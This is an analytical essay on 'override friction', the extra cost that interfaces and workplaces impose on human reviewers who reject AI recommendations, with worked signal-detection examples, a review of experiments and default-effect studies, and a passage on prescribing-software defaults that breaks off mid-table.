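# Measuring how hard an interface makes it to override an AI

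## What is override friction?

Override friction is the extra time, effort, permission or personal risk involved in overriding an AI's recommendation rather than accepting it. Researchers study it as part of human oversight, in which a person checks what an automated system proposes and steps in when it is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems, and organisations often provide it by having an employee review the software's recommendation before the decision is final. Override friction partly determines how well that employee can correct the software.

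In an invented example, a case officer who decides applications for housing support opens a file. At the top of the screen is an AI's recommendation to refuse the application because the applicant earns too much. To accept the recommendation, she clicks once and the next file opens. To reject it, she has to click, choose a reason category from a menu and type an explanation of at least 120 characters, or roughly twenty words. The AI is wrong. It has treated a one-off back payment on the June payslip as regular income, and the applicant qualifies. A Home Office tool for immigration cases in Britain resembles this arrangement.

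A reviewer overrides an AI when they reject, change or reverse what it recommends or is about to do. The definition includes what an AI is about to do so that it covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Someone who stops an agent just before it deletes a folder has overridden it, much as the officer does when she grants the housing support. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses the wider term "intervention", which also covers escalating a decision or retraining the whole system.

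Friction is a difference between two paths. Write C(override) for everything that rejecting a recommendation costs the officer, and C(accept) for everything that accepting it costs her. Then

override friction = C(override) − C(accept)

If each file takes ten seconds to load before either button works, accepting and overriding both take ten seconds longer. The difference between them stays the same, so the slow screen adds no override friction, even if it annoys the user. If every click takes ten seconds to register, friction rises because overriding takes more clicks than accepting. Friction can also fall without overrides getting any quicker. If an office required a twenty-word explanation for every decision, not just for overrides, the typing would no longer add to the difference. The difference can also be zero or negative.

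Designers often use "friction" more loosely. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies the word to deliberate slow-downs, such as waiting periods and dialog boxes that prompt people to reflect before they act. Such a pause is override friction only if it hinders people more when they override the AI than when they accept its output. The term "override friction" is rarely used. *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulated test environment for psychologists working with diagnostic AI, uses "override frictions" for confirmation steps that designers can adjust before clinicians encounter them.

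Other writers describe much of the same idea under different names. Gaube and colleagues list effort and economic or reputational cost among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP), includes a question for organisations about how easily their staff can go against the algorithm. Both consider the burden of overriding without subtracting the burden of accepting.

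### The parts of the cost

The most visible part of override friction is the number of steps and the time they take. The officer accepts with one click, but to override she has to click, read through a menu, choose a category and write something. Perhaps no category fits a misread payslip, and she spends half a minute deciding which is least wrong.

Typing involves composing as well as pressing keys. The officer knows what went wrong with the payslip, but she still has to explain it in a sentence that a stranger could follow, and keep typing until the counter reaches 120. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) point out that one answer in a labelling task often requires extra work of this sort, such as a justification or a follow-up question, and that people are likely to notice this and favour the answer that avoids it. In their experiment, some participants could mark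 an AI's figure as incorrect with a click, while others also had to type the right figure. Those who had to type marked fewer figures as wrong.

Some overrides need another person's permission. If only a supervisor can reverse a recommended refusal above a certain sum, the officer has to find the supervisor, make her case and wait while the file stays on her list. People can also have formal permission to override but be unable to use it. AP gives the example of a manager who sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but who has never received instructions for changing anything in the system.

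Fear of blame can discourage an override without making it take any longer. If the officer accepts a refusal that turns out to be wrong, she has done what the system recommended, but if she overrides one that turns out to be right, the mistake is recorded under her name with twenty words of her reasoning. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, describes operators who hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the recommendation later proves correct. AP reports that staff in Polish employment offices rarely went against their system's results for fear of punishment. Their handbook told them that the system recorded every change.

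Overriding also takes the effort of finding grounds to disagree. The officer can accept the refusal without opening the payslip, but to override it she has to open the payslip, notice the back payment and know that the rules exclude it. When the data are specialised, she may doubt that she is qualified to challenge the result at all, a hesitation that the EDPS also describes. She also needs grounds that others will accept. AP imagines an assessor who thinks after a job interview that the candidate lacks leadership, then finds that an algorithm has scored the candidate's leadership at 9 based on a cover letter. The assessor's impression may be sound, but it is much harder to put in writing than a numerical score.

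Whether the search for grounds to override counts as friction depends on how the reviewer works. An officer who opens every payslip before deciding does the search whether she accepts or overrides, so it cancels out. It does not cancel out for an officer who sometimes accepts files unread, because she has to read a file before she can override the AI on it. The other parts of friction depend less on the reviewer's habits. Seconds, signatures and fear have no common unit, so the subtraction above works as a definition, but anyone who wants a numerical measure has to decide separately how to treat each part.

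### Defaults and early answers

Two features of a screen can favour the AI's answer without adding a click to the override. One is a default, the outcome that takes effect if the reviewer does nothing or changes nothing. Suppose the housing office alters its software so that a recommended refusal goes out on Friday unless the officer steps in. Overriding takes the same click, category and explanation as before, but accepting now takes no action. Friction is the difference in effort between overriding and accepting, so making acceptance easier raises it just as making an override harder would. The increase here is only one click, but that probably understates the change, because an officer who never opens the file, whether through illness or a full inbox, has now accepted the refusal.

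The other feature is the order in which information appears. The officer reads "refuse" at the top of the screen before she has seen any documents. This can cause anchoring, in which the first value or answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. AP's example is a person whom a system has marked as a potential fraudster, a label that influences how the assessor judges the case from then on. To disagree, the officer has to reject an answer she already has in mind, which is harder than only having to reach her own. She could instead record her own view before seeing the AI's, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls a pre-commitment mechanism.

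Anchoring differs from the effort of clicking and typing. That effort affects whether an officer records a disagreement she has already formed. An early answer affects whether she forms one at all, and if it persuades her, she has nothing to override. There is still a practical reason to treat the two together, because a designer can change either without changing the AI, and either can leave a wrong recommendation in place.

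### Missed errors and wrong overrides

The AI's recommendation can be right or wrong, and the officer can accept or override it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The AI is right to recommend refusal | The AI is wrong to recommend refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer accepts** | Correct refusal | Missed error |
| **The officer overrides** | Wrong override | Corrected error |

A missed error is a wrong AI recommendation that the reviewer accepts, and a wrong override is a correct recommendation that the reviewer rejects. Beck and colleagues call these undercorrection and overcorrection. They measure missed errors as a share of the AI's wrong recommendations, and wrong overrides as a share of its correct ones. Separate rates are useful because a reviewer who accepted everything would have no wrong overrides but would miss every error.

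The officer has to write the 120 characters whether the AI misread the payslip or she did. Friction can therefore cause a missed error, but it can also prevent a wrong override if an officer with a weak hunch decides it isn't worth writing up. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger in a given setting.

### Interface, workplace and person

Suppose the officer accepts the wrong refusal. The cause could be the interface, the workplace or the officer herself. One way to tell them apart is to imagine changing one thing at a time. If the same officer in the same office would have caught the error on a different screen, the interface made the difference. If she would have caught it on the same screen in an office with no countersignatures and no penalties for mistakes, the workplace did. If a colleague at the next desk, with the same software and the same manager, would have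 caught it, the cause is something about the officer, such as what she knows, how tired she is or how much she trusts the AI.

Gaube and colleagues make a similar division into technical, organisational and human factors. Override friction comes from the interface and the workplace, while a person's circumstances and temperament determine how much it hinders them. Writing twenty words, for example, takes more effort for someone working in a second language than for a fast typist. The sources of friction also affect each other. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. With a target of forty files a day, each minute the officer spends on the form makes the target harder to meet, even though the form is no longer than before.

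The best-known explanation on the personal side is automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), define it as over-reliance on an automated system, which can lead people to favour the system's output even when other information contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes two forms of the bias, acting on a system's bad advice and overlooking a problem the system failed to flag.

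Automation bias and friction can lead to the same uncorrected error. One officer believes the AI and never opens the payslip. Another opens it and sees the back payment, but clicks "accept" because there is an explanation box to fill in and little time. A shorter form would help the second officer but do little for the first. In practice the two causes are hard to separate, because the design of the work also affects the bias. Bengio and colleagues note that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for their decisions. CSET's *Summary of “AI Safety and Automation Bias”* likewise places the problem at the levels of the user, the technical design and the organisation's processes.

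Much of the research has nonetheless focused on the person overseeing the AI. *How Context Matters*, a study of how caseworkers oversee a profiling algorithm in Poland's public employment services, criticises earlier work for concentrating on people's cognitive limitations and largely ignoring their surroundings. It identifies policy, organisation, professional norms and technology as influences on oversight. A researcher who looked only for automation bias could easily mistake a caseworker's reasonable fear of having to explain themselves for misplaced trust in the algorithm.

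### Friction and the override rate

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that reviewers override. An organisation that logs its decisions can calculate it in minutes, but a low rate does not reliably indicate high friction, because the rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In a hypothetical example, two offices each handle 100 recommendations. In the first, the AI is wrong twice, rejecting takes one click, and the officer catches both errors, so the override rate is 2%. In the second, the AI is wrong twenty times, and the officer must enter a category and 120 characters of text to reject a recommendation. She corrects ten errors and lets ten through, so the override rate is 10%. The second office has more friction but five times the override rate, because its AI makes ten times as many mistakes.

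A change in the override rate within one office is also ambiguous. Overrides may fall because a manager has added a countersignature, because the supplier has improved the AI, or because more of the cases in that period were easy. Friction is what someone would have to do to override the AI, so it exists even when the AI makes no mistakes and nobody has a reason to disagree. AP therefore suggests that organisations track how often assessors reject an algorithm's outcome, but only as a starting point for further investigation.

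## How does a small cost of disagreeing change which AI errors get corrected?

An officer who doubts a recommendation is rarely certain it is wrong, and friction is more likely to stop her from overriding it when she has a hunch than when she is nearly sure. A short calculation shows how sure she must be for an override to be worth the effort, and how many of the AI's errors go uncorrected as a result.

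### The decision rule

Suppose the officer thinks the AI is wrong with probability p. Overriding a wrong recommendation gains her B, the benefit of putting the error right. Overriding a correct one loses her H, the harm of replacing a good decision with a bad one. In both cases she also pays c, the override friction. If accepting counts as zero, her expected gain from overriding is

p × B − (1 − p) × H − c

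Overriding pays if this is more than zero, which happens when

p > (H + c) / (B + H)

If B and H both equal 10, the threshold without friction is 10/20, or 0.5, so she overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely to be wrong than right. The threshold rises to 0.6 when c is 2 and to 0.8 when c is 6. At c = 10 it reaches 1, and she never gains by overriding, because even when she is certain of the error, the burden of the form equals the benefit of the correction.

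The effect depends on how large c is relative to the stakes. If B and H were both 100, a friction of 2 would raise the threshold only from 0.5 to 0.51. But B and H are the stakes as the officer feels them. A wrongly refused applicant may lose a home, while the officer may face only an awkward conversation if the applicant appeals. Because she bears all of the friction herself, a twenty-word form can be large relative to her stake even when it is trivial relative to the applicant's.

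These numbers are only illustrative, since the parts of friction have no common unit. The rule assumes that reviewers behave roughly as if they weighed the trouble of overriding against its likely benefit, even though they don't actually do the calculation. Experiments can test this assumption.

### From the threshold to the errors caught

The number of errors the officer catches depends both on her threshold, which is how sure she must be before she overrides the AI, and on how well she can tell a wrong recommendation from a correct one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse decisions based on uncertain evidence, treats these separately. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives the example of a commuter who looks out of the window each morning, drives if it looks like rain and otherwise cycles. A commuter who hates getting wet will drive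 at the first cloud. They will mistakenly cycle on fewer wet days and mistakenly drive on more dry ones, but they will be no better at predicting rain.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory to study how people detect faulty AI outputs. The officer is trying to detect wrong recommendations instead of rain. In this example, each file gives her an overall impression of how suspicious the recommendation looks, expressed as a score, x. Correct recommendations score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2. Each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the curves overlap, and a correct recommendation can look more suspicious than a wrong one.

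The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is her discriminability, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). At d′ = 0, she could not tell the two kinds apart. At d′ = 2, a value that *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law* also uses for illustration, a cut-off halfway between the averages would sort 84% of each kind correctly. The officer overrides every recommendation that scores above her cut-off. In this model, friction raises the cut-off but does not change d′, so she needs stronger evidence before she overrides.

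To find the cut-off, suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases. Before she opens a file, the odds of an error are 0.2 to 0.8, or one to four. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a given score is among wrong recommendations than among correct ones. For these two bell curves the ratio is e^(2x − 2), so the odds of an error after she has looked are

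¼ × e^(2x − 2)

Without friction she overrides when the odds are better than even. The likelihood ratio must then exceed 4, which requires a score above 1 + ½ ln 4, or about 1.69. With friction, the ratio must exceed

4 × (H + c) / (B − c)

The cost of disagreeing, c, appears twice because it adds to the loss from a wrong override and reduces the gain from a justified one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the general formula for the required likelihood ratio as the odds that a statement is true multiplied by a ratio of the stakes, with no separate term for friction. In the example, the evidence for overriding needs a likelihood ratio of 4 without friction, 6 at c = 2 and 16 at c = 6.

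The share of wrong recommendations that score above the cut-off is the rate of errors caught, and the share of correct ones above it is the rate of wrong overrides. Joint accuracy is the share of all files that have the right decision once the officer has accepted or overridden the AI's recommendation.

| Friction (c) | She overrides if p exceeds | Cut-off score | Errors caught | Wrong overrides | Joint accuracy |
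|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.69 | 62.1% | 4.5% | 88.8% |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.90 | 54.1% | 2.9% | 88.5% |
| 6 | 0.8 | 2.39 | 35.0% | 0.9% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 1 | none | 0% | 0% | 80.0% |

In the top row, joint accuracy is 0.2 × 0.621 + 0.8 × 0.955 = 0.888. In the bottom row, the officer accepts everything, so joint accuracy equals the AI's accuracy.

### Why joint accuracy hides the loss

As c rises from 0 to 6, the share of the AI's errors that the officer catches falls from 62% to 35%, but joint accuracy falls by only 2.5 percentage points because she also overrides fewer correct recommendations. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 200 are wrong. At c = 0, she misses 76 of those and wrongly overrides 36 correct ones, which makes 112 wrong decisions. At c = 2, she misses 92 and wrongly overrides 23, which makes 115. The total rises by only three, even though 16 more applicants are affected by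 an uncorrected AI error.

Raising c from 0 to 2 makes little difference to the total number of errors, partly because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by four to one. A drop of 1.6 points in the wrong override rate spares 13 files, which nearly makes up for a drop of 8 points in the share of errors caught. The officer also gives up her least certain overrides first. Of the 29 she gives up over this range, 16 would have corrected an error and 13 would have been mistakes. Further increases do more damage, because about 70% of the roughly 55 overrides she gives up as c rises from 2 to 6 would have corrected an error.

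Joint accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In the housing office, a missed error leaves an eligible person without support, while a wrong override pays support to someone who earns slightly too much. If the missed error is five times as bad, the total harm from these decisions rises by 16% at c = 2 and by 58% at c = 6. If wrong overrides are the worse mistake, the added friction could reduce the harm, even though joint accuracy would be the same.

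The difference is also hard to detect statistically. An office comparing a screen with no friction to one where c is 2 would need about 200,000 files on each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in joint accuracy at the usual 5% significance level. It would need only about 3,000 on each to detect the fall in errors caught, but for that it would have to know which recommendations were wrong, for instance by planting errors itself (a seeded-error test).

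A similar shift can occur in real people without showing up in their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people to judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But participants who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to decide that the theme was present, so they made a different mix of errors. Those who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation needed about as much evidence as those with no AI. Knowledge of the task improved people's discrimination but did not prevent the shift. The experiment varied how the AI presented its help, not how hard that help was to reject, so it supports the point about accuracy but does not test the prediction about friction.

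Conversely, accuracy can change without anyone being able to tell why. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that check other AI systems' recommendations, points out that a checker's accuracy may change because it tells good work from bad more reliably or because it has become more likely to reject both.

### When friction stops people looking

The table assumes the officer studies every file and only then decides whether an override is worth it. But friction can also make studying the file less worthwhile, because she gains less from any error she finds. In the example, reading a file carefully is worth an average of 0.88 to her when c is 0. This is what she gains from the errors she catches, minus what she loses through wrong overrides. The average falls to 0.59 at c = 2 and 0.17 at c = 6.

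Suppose that opening the payslip and checking the rules costs her 0.5. She would still do it at c = 2, but at c = 6 it would no longer be worthwhile. She would then accept every recommendation unread and catch none of the errors, instead of 35% of them. An experiment that makes participants look at every case could therefore underestimate the effect of friction in an office where nobody checks whether staff look.

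*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) formally models a worker who can hand a task to an AI and who faces both costs, one for verifying the AI's output and another for redoing the task after finding an error. In the example that the paper plots, reducing the cost of redoing the task by a fifth barely changed the quality of the work. By the calculation above, such a change would matter most to a reviewer who is already close to giving up on checking.

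### What people did when correcting took extra work

The prediction so far comes from arithmetic about an imaginary officer. Beck and colleagues ran the most direct test of it with real people in their experiment on typed corrections. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that offers paid research tasks. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a figure that the AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020, and the participant had to mark the figure as correct or incorrect.

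The researchers had written the AI's figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. They based the errors on mistakes language models had made with the same kind of table. Some of the wrong figures came from the wrong year or emissions category, some had a mistyped digit, and some broke the instructions' rules about which figures counted.

The experiment varied three things independently, which produced eight groups of about 350 people.

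- Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.
- The AI's figures in the first three tables were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables because the first three were part of the treatment. The AI was wrong in four of those seven and right in three.

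The extra typing significantly reduced corrections, as the researchers had predicted in a preregistered plan. People who had to enter a figure missed more of the AI's errors but made fewer wrong overrides. Overall, they were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66% for people who only had to click. If the typing requirement made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Beck and colleagues report what they describe as a weak tendency for people to underreport errors to avoid work.

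They then ran a regression, a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between participants. It also showed fewer corrections and fewer wrong overrides, but no change in accuracy. The regression is not obviously better than the raw comparison, because participants were randomly assigned to the typing requirement and the model adjusts for time spent on the task, which typing could itself have affected. But the raw comparison's accuracy gain of two percentage points is small, and it was one of many comparisons. The safest reading is that the requirement changed which mistakes people made without making them less accurate overall.

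The direction of both changes fits the threshold rule, but the accuracy result fits less well. With four wrong figures and three correct ones, accuracy can only have held steady if the wrong override rate fell by about 1.3 points for every point the missed error rate rose. In the worked example, friction always lowers joint accuracy because the officer starts at the threshold that gives the most correct decisions. The participants may have started below that threshold and overridden too readily. Judging one of the AI's correct figures, from a BlackBerry report, required knowledge of two ways of accounting for electricity, and only 21% of people judged it correctly. Extra work could improve accuracy by discouraging people from overriding correct figures like this one.

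Another explanation is that having to enter a figure led participants to check the AI's answer. To type the right number, they had to find it in the table, and those who found nothing better than the AI's number might have realised that the AI was right. The experiment cannot separate the effect of checking from the effect of effort, because the same requirement added both. A condition with equally tedious but uninformative typing, such as copying out a reference number, would help to separate them.

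Average accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Here it was wrong in four cases out of seven, far more often than an AI an organisation would normally deploy, so anyone who accepted all seven figures would have scored only 43%. If the AI had been wrong less often, the fall in wrong overrides would have counted for more in the average, and the typing requirement could have looked better on accuracy even though people still missed a larger share of the errors.

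### Attitudes, first impressions and money

About 1,200 of the experiment's participants had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, and their attitudes predicted performance better than any other characteristic. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also made more wrong overrides, as one would expect if they assigned a higher p to the same evidence and so crossed the rule's threshold sooner. They were also more accurate overall, but most of the figures in the task were wrong, which favoured suspicion. The same suspicion might not improve accuracy with a better AI.

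Whether the AI was right or wrong in the first three tables made no meaningful difference to how participants judged the rest. That counts against a simple version of the theory that reviewers keep revising their estimate of how often the AI fails, since someone who had just seen three wrong figures in a row should then expect more errors and override more readily. Three tables may have been too few to shift a settled opinion. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants may have assessed every table afresh.

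The bonus made no meaningful difference either. Under the rule, the same friction should matter less when the stakes are larger. But if everyone had an equal chance of the bonus, it was worth an average of 7.5 pence for the whole task, so the result is weak evidence about people with more to gain or lose.

Some errors were hard to spot. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped digits and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the accounting rules. Removing the typing would not have helped participants who did not know a figure was wrong.

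### How the result became simpler

Beck and colleagues' original abstract gives a more worrying impression than their results section. In the abstract, they write that requiring corrections reduced people's engagement and made them more likely to accept incorrect suggestions, and they present this as a sign of cognitive shortcuts. They mention neither the fall in wrong overrides nor the accuracy figures. In the abstract of the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, they no longer refer to reduced engagement, and they describe the typing requirement more exactly. They still report only that people made fewer corrections and accepted more errors.

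In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence of automation bias and report that people were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. That is accurate but gives only half of the result, and a reader would reasonably assume that the extra effort made people worse at the task. "Automation bias" is also a questionable label for this part of the experiment, because the typing requirement changed how much effort it took to disagree with the AI, not how reliable the AI looked. The finding about attitudes is a better example.

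Whether the shorter version misleads depends on what the review is for. If the review is meant to catch AI errors, the rise in missed errors matters more than the steady accuracy. But if a wrong override does as much harm as a missed error, the experiment gives no reason to remove the typing.

For organisations that want more corrections, Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the task between two groups. One group would judge whether the AI's figures are right, and the other would supply correct values for the figures the first group rejects. Marking a figure as wrong would then take no more work than marking it as right. Based on their results, the first group would probably also reject more figures that were correct.

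The experiment covers a narrow setting. The participants were not experts, faced no consequences beyond the possible bonus, and finished after ten tables. Beck and colleagues note that the typing might feel more burdensome over a longer task, which would increase the effect. No group worked without AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how the participants would have done on their own. It also cannot show how a loan officer behaves when rejecting the AI's credit recommendation requires a written justification, which Beck and colleagues single out for future research.

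### A simulated clinician

The largest reported effect of making disagreement slightly harder comes from *SimClinician*, the simulated test environment for psychologists. Adding a confirmation step to overrides raised acceptance of the AI's suggestions by 22.9 percentage points. A program, rather than psychologists, made all 480,000 decisions, on cases that the designers had generated from 276 recorded interviews.

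For each case, the program assigns probabilities to confirming, raising and lowering the AI's severity rating, then picks one of these actions at random, weighted by those probabilities. Friction is a threshold, γ. If the program picks an override (raising or lowering the rating) whose probability is below γ, it confirms the AI's rating instead. No rule turns a confirmation into an override, so more friction can only increase acceptance or leave it unchanged. The designers therefore built the direction of the effect into the code, and its size follows from the values they chose.

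The paper nevertheless describes the confirmation step as a guardrail that improves safety. A higher acceptance rate doesn't show this, because the rate counts missed errors as well as correct acceptances. In the housing example, raising c from 0 to 6 increases acceptance from 84% to 92%, while the share of errors caught falls from 62% to 35%. The paper also concludes that the extra step adds little time, because 95% of decisions took no more than about 139 milliseconds. But that is how long software takes to press a button, and a psychologist would need longer to reconsider a diagnosis.

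*SimClinician* compares its result with studies of real clinicians in which hospital prompts required a reason for an override, but the resemblance does not make the simulation a further test of those findings. In its discussion of ethics, the paper warns against mistaking simulated gains for clinical ones. It recommends a pilot with a small group of clinicians, whose behaviour would then determine the program's settings. A simulator tuned this way could help designers choose which screens to test next. At present, the 23% only illustrates an assumption about how clinicians respond to friction.

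## How strongly do defaults and pre-filled answers hold?

People often keep the answer a form already contains, even when one click would change it. Under the threshold rule, a single extra click should hardly matter because it makes overriding only slightly harder, so a default must do more than add physical work.

### Why people keep a default

Suppose the housing form opens with "refuse" already selected. Psychologists usually give three reasons why the officer might leave it there: effort, implied endorsement and a shifted reference point. These lead to different predictions about what happens if the designers let the officer change the answer with one click.

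If the default holds because overriding it takes effort, it should have much less influence here, because almost no work remains. Some of the effect might persist, since the officer still has to read the file and decide whether "refuse" is wrong.

Implied endorsement means the user takes the preselected answer as advice from whoever set up the form. Making "grant" easier to reach doesn't change that advice, so the default should hold about as well as before. The default's effect should depend on how much she trusts the people who chose it, and should disappear if she learns that the software selects an answer at random.

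If the default shifts her reference point, the person deciding the application treats "refuse" as the current state of the case and thinks about what changing it would give up. People tend to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so she may give more weight to the money the office would spend than to the help the applicant would receive. Fewer clicks should make little difference either, but describing the application as undecided should weaken the default.

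The effect of a default is harder to isolate when an AI recommends the answer, because the recommendation is already an endorsement, whether or not the software also pre-selects the answer. To measure what pre-selection adds, a researcher would have to show the same AI answer on two screens and pre-select it on only one. Comparing a pre-selected AI answer with a blank form would mix the effect of the advice with the effect of the default.

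### A default that takes one click to change

The best-known experiment on a one-click default comes from a 2003 paper by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. They asked 161 people to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their status as organ donors. When the state's default was to be a donor, 82% agreed to donate, compared with 42% when the default was not to be one.

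Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023), in *Defaults versus framing*, repeated the experiment as part of a preregistered study of 1,920 people. For two groups, one answer was already selected, and anyone who disagreed had to click the other before clicking "next". When the default was to donate, 73.5% agreed to donate, compared with 62.5% when the default was not to donate. This gap was 11 percentage points, down from 40 in the original experiment. A third group saw no selected answer, and 69.7% agreed. Most of the gap therefore came from the "not a donor" default lowering consent. The difference between the donor default and no default could be due to chance.

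An 11-point gap is still large when changing the answer takes one click, which suggests that physical effort isn't the only cause. The experiment doesn't separate the other explanations, because the instructions described the default as the state's policy, which participants could have read as a recommendation, as the status quo, or as both.

Chandrashekar and colleagues also repeated an older experiment, in which people chose whether to hear about future health surveys, and found no overall default effect. About 61% agreed whichever answer was the default. The wording mattered far more, with 92% agreeing to be notified when the option was "Notify me" and only 29% when it was "Do NOT notify me". Some participants may have misread the negative version. In a variant about organ donation information, the wording had the opposite effect, so the results don't support a simple rule about phrasing.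 They do suggest keeping the button wording the same on both screens when testing a default.

### The average effect and the missing studies

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons with a total of 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). In comparisons with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. The organ donation effect was about d = 0.86 in the original experiment and d = 0.24 in the repeat.

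The results varied widely. Defaults had a clear effect in the expected direction in 46 comparisons, no clear effect in ten, and the opposite effect in two. To look for reasons, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters judge how far each study's design drew on endorsement, ease of keeping the default, and the reference point. Defaults had stronger effects in studies that scored higher on endorsement or the reference point. Ease of keeping the default made no detectable difference.

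That is weak evidence against a role for effort, because few of the studies varied how hard the default was to change. Governments and companies do vary this difficulty. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, and later required a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023) includes five results on interventions that made an option less convenient. Their average effect was 0.67, but with so few results, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.19. For defaults, the average was 0.58 across fourteen results.

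All these averages may be too high. Researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, so a review of published work can make an intervention look more effective than it is. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing. They advise caution, though, because such checks can mislead when results vary so much.

The main dispute is over a larger collection of 447 results on nudges, which change how a choice is presented without removing any options. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues put the average effect at 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that combines several models of how results go missing, and the average fell to 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12,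 and the evidence was almost evenly balanced between an average effect and none. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the estimate for this group was 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero average, which comes from models in which the true effects of different nudges follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. Yet 91% of the published estimates are positive, so the models can only fit the data if many negative results went unpublished. A pattern in which few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot would fit the data equally well. Even in the model that Maier and colleagues used, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26.

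The critique is persuasive about the zero, but other evidence also suggests that the published averages are inflated. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos, who had the complete trial records of two organisations that test nudges for public bodies. Nudges raised uptake by an average of 1.4 percentage points in those trials, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 269 meta-analyses, which covered incentives and other methods as well as nudges. Correcting for missing studies cut the average effect from 0.17 to 0.06, which was still clearly above zero.

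For someone designing a review screen, the spread of results matters more than the average. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues conclude in a review that nobody can yet reliably predict whether a particular nudge will work, do nothing or backfire. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) offers a partial guide, reporting that people's susceptibility to a nudge depends on whether they already wanted the option it favours. If that carries over to the housing office, a pre-selected "refuse" would have little effect on an officer who has seen the back payment and wants to grant the application, and more on one who has not formed a view.

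### Defaults in prescribing software

Hospitals have changed the defaults in their prescribing software to test whether doctors, despite their training and responsibility for patients, accept what the computer fills in. *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates* (2026) describes systems that fill in the generic version of a drug unless the prescriber specifies otherwise. Several studies give before-and-after figures for opioid painkillers, where the default is the number of tablets.

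Ancker, Gossey and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing*, studied a default of 12 tablets, a three-day supply, at two organisations in New York. Prescribers could type over the number without giving a reason. The researchers measured part of the friction directly by counting clicks and keystrokes. A prescription that followed the guideline took 9, and one that departed from it took 24.

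At an academic medical practice, the share of new prescriptions for three days or less rose from an average of 12% to 31%. The share was already growing before the default took effect, and the default's estimated effect after allowing for this trend was about 11 percentage points. At a community health centre, where about 44% of prescriptions already met the guideline, the increase was 7 points and could have been due to chance. Ancker and colleagues suggest that the health centre had less room for improvement. But the uncertainty range around the 7-point increase includes 11 points, so the default may have worked equally well at both sites.

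The health centre is also relevant to the effort explanation. Its prescription forms had been blank, so a prescription took 24 keystrokes whatever the quantity. The new default cut a short prescription to 9 keystrokes and left a longer one at 24. Friction, the extra work of writing a longer prescription, rose from zero to 15 keystrokes, yet staff wrote 147 short prescriptions in the six months after the change, compared with 148 in the six months before.

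The clearest estimate of the effect on prescribing comes from a randomised trial, *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021). The trial assigned 36 clinics and emergency departments in the Bronx either to a default of 10 tablets or to their existing settings, which were usually 30 tablets or blank. The table gives the share of new prescriptions that were for 10 tablets or fewer.

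| | Before | After | Change |
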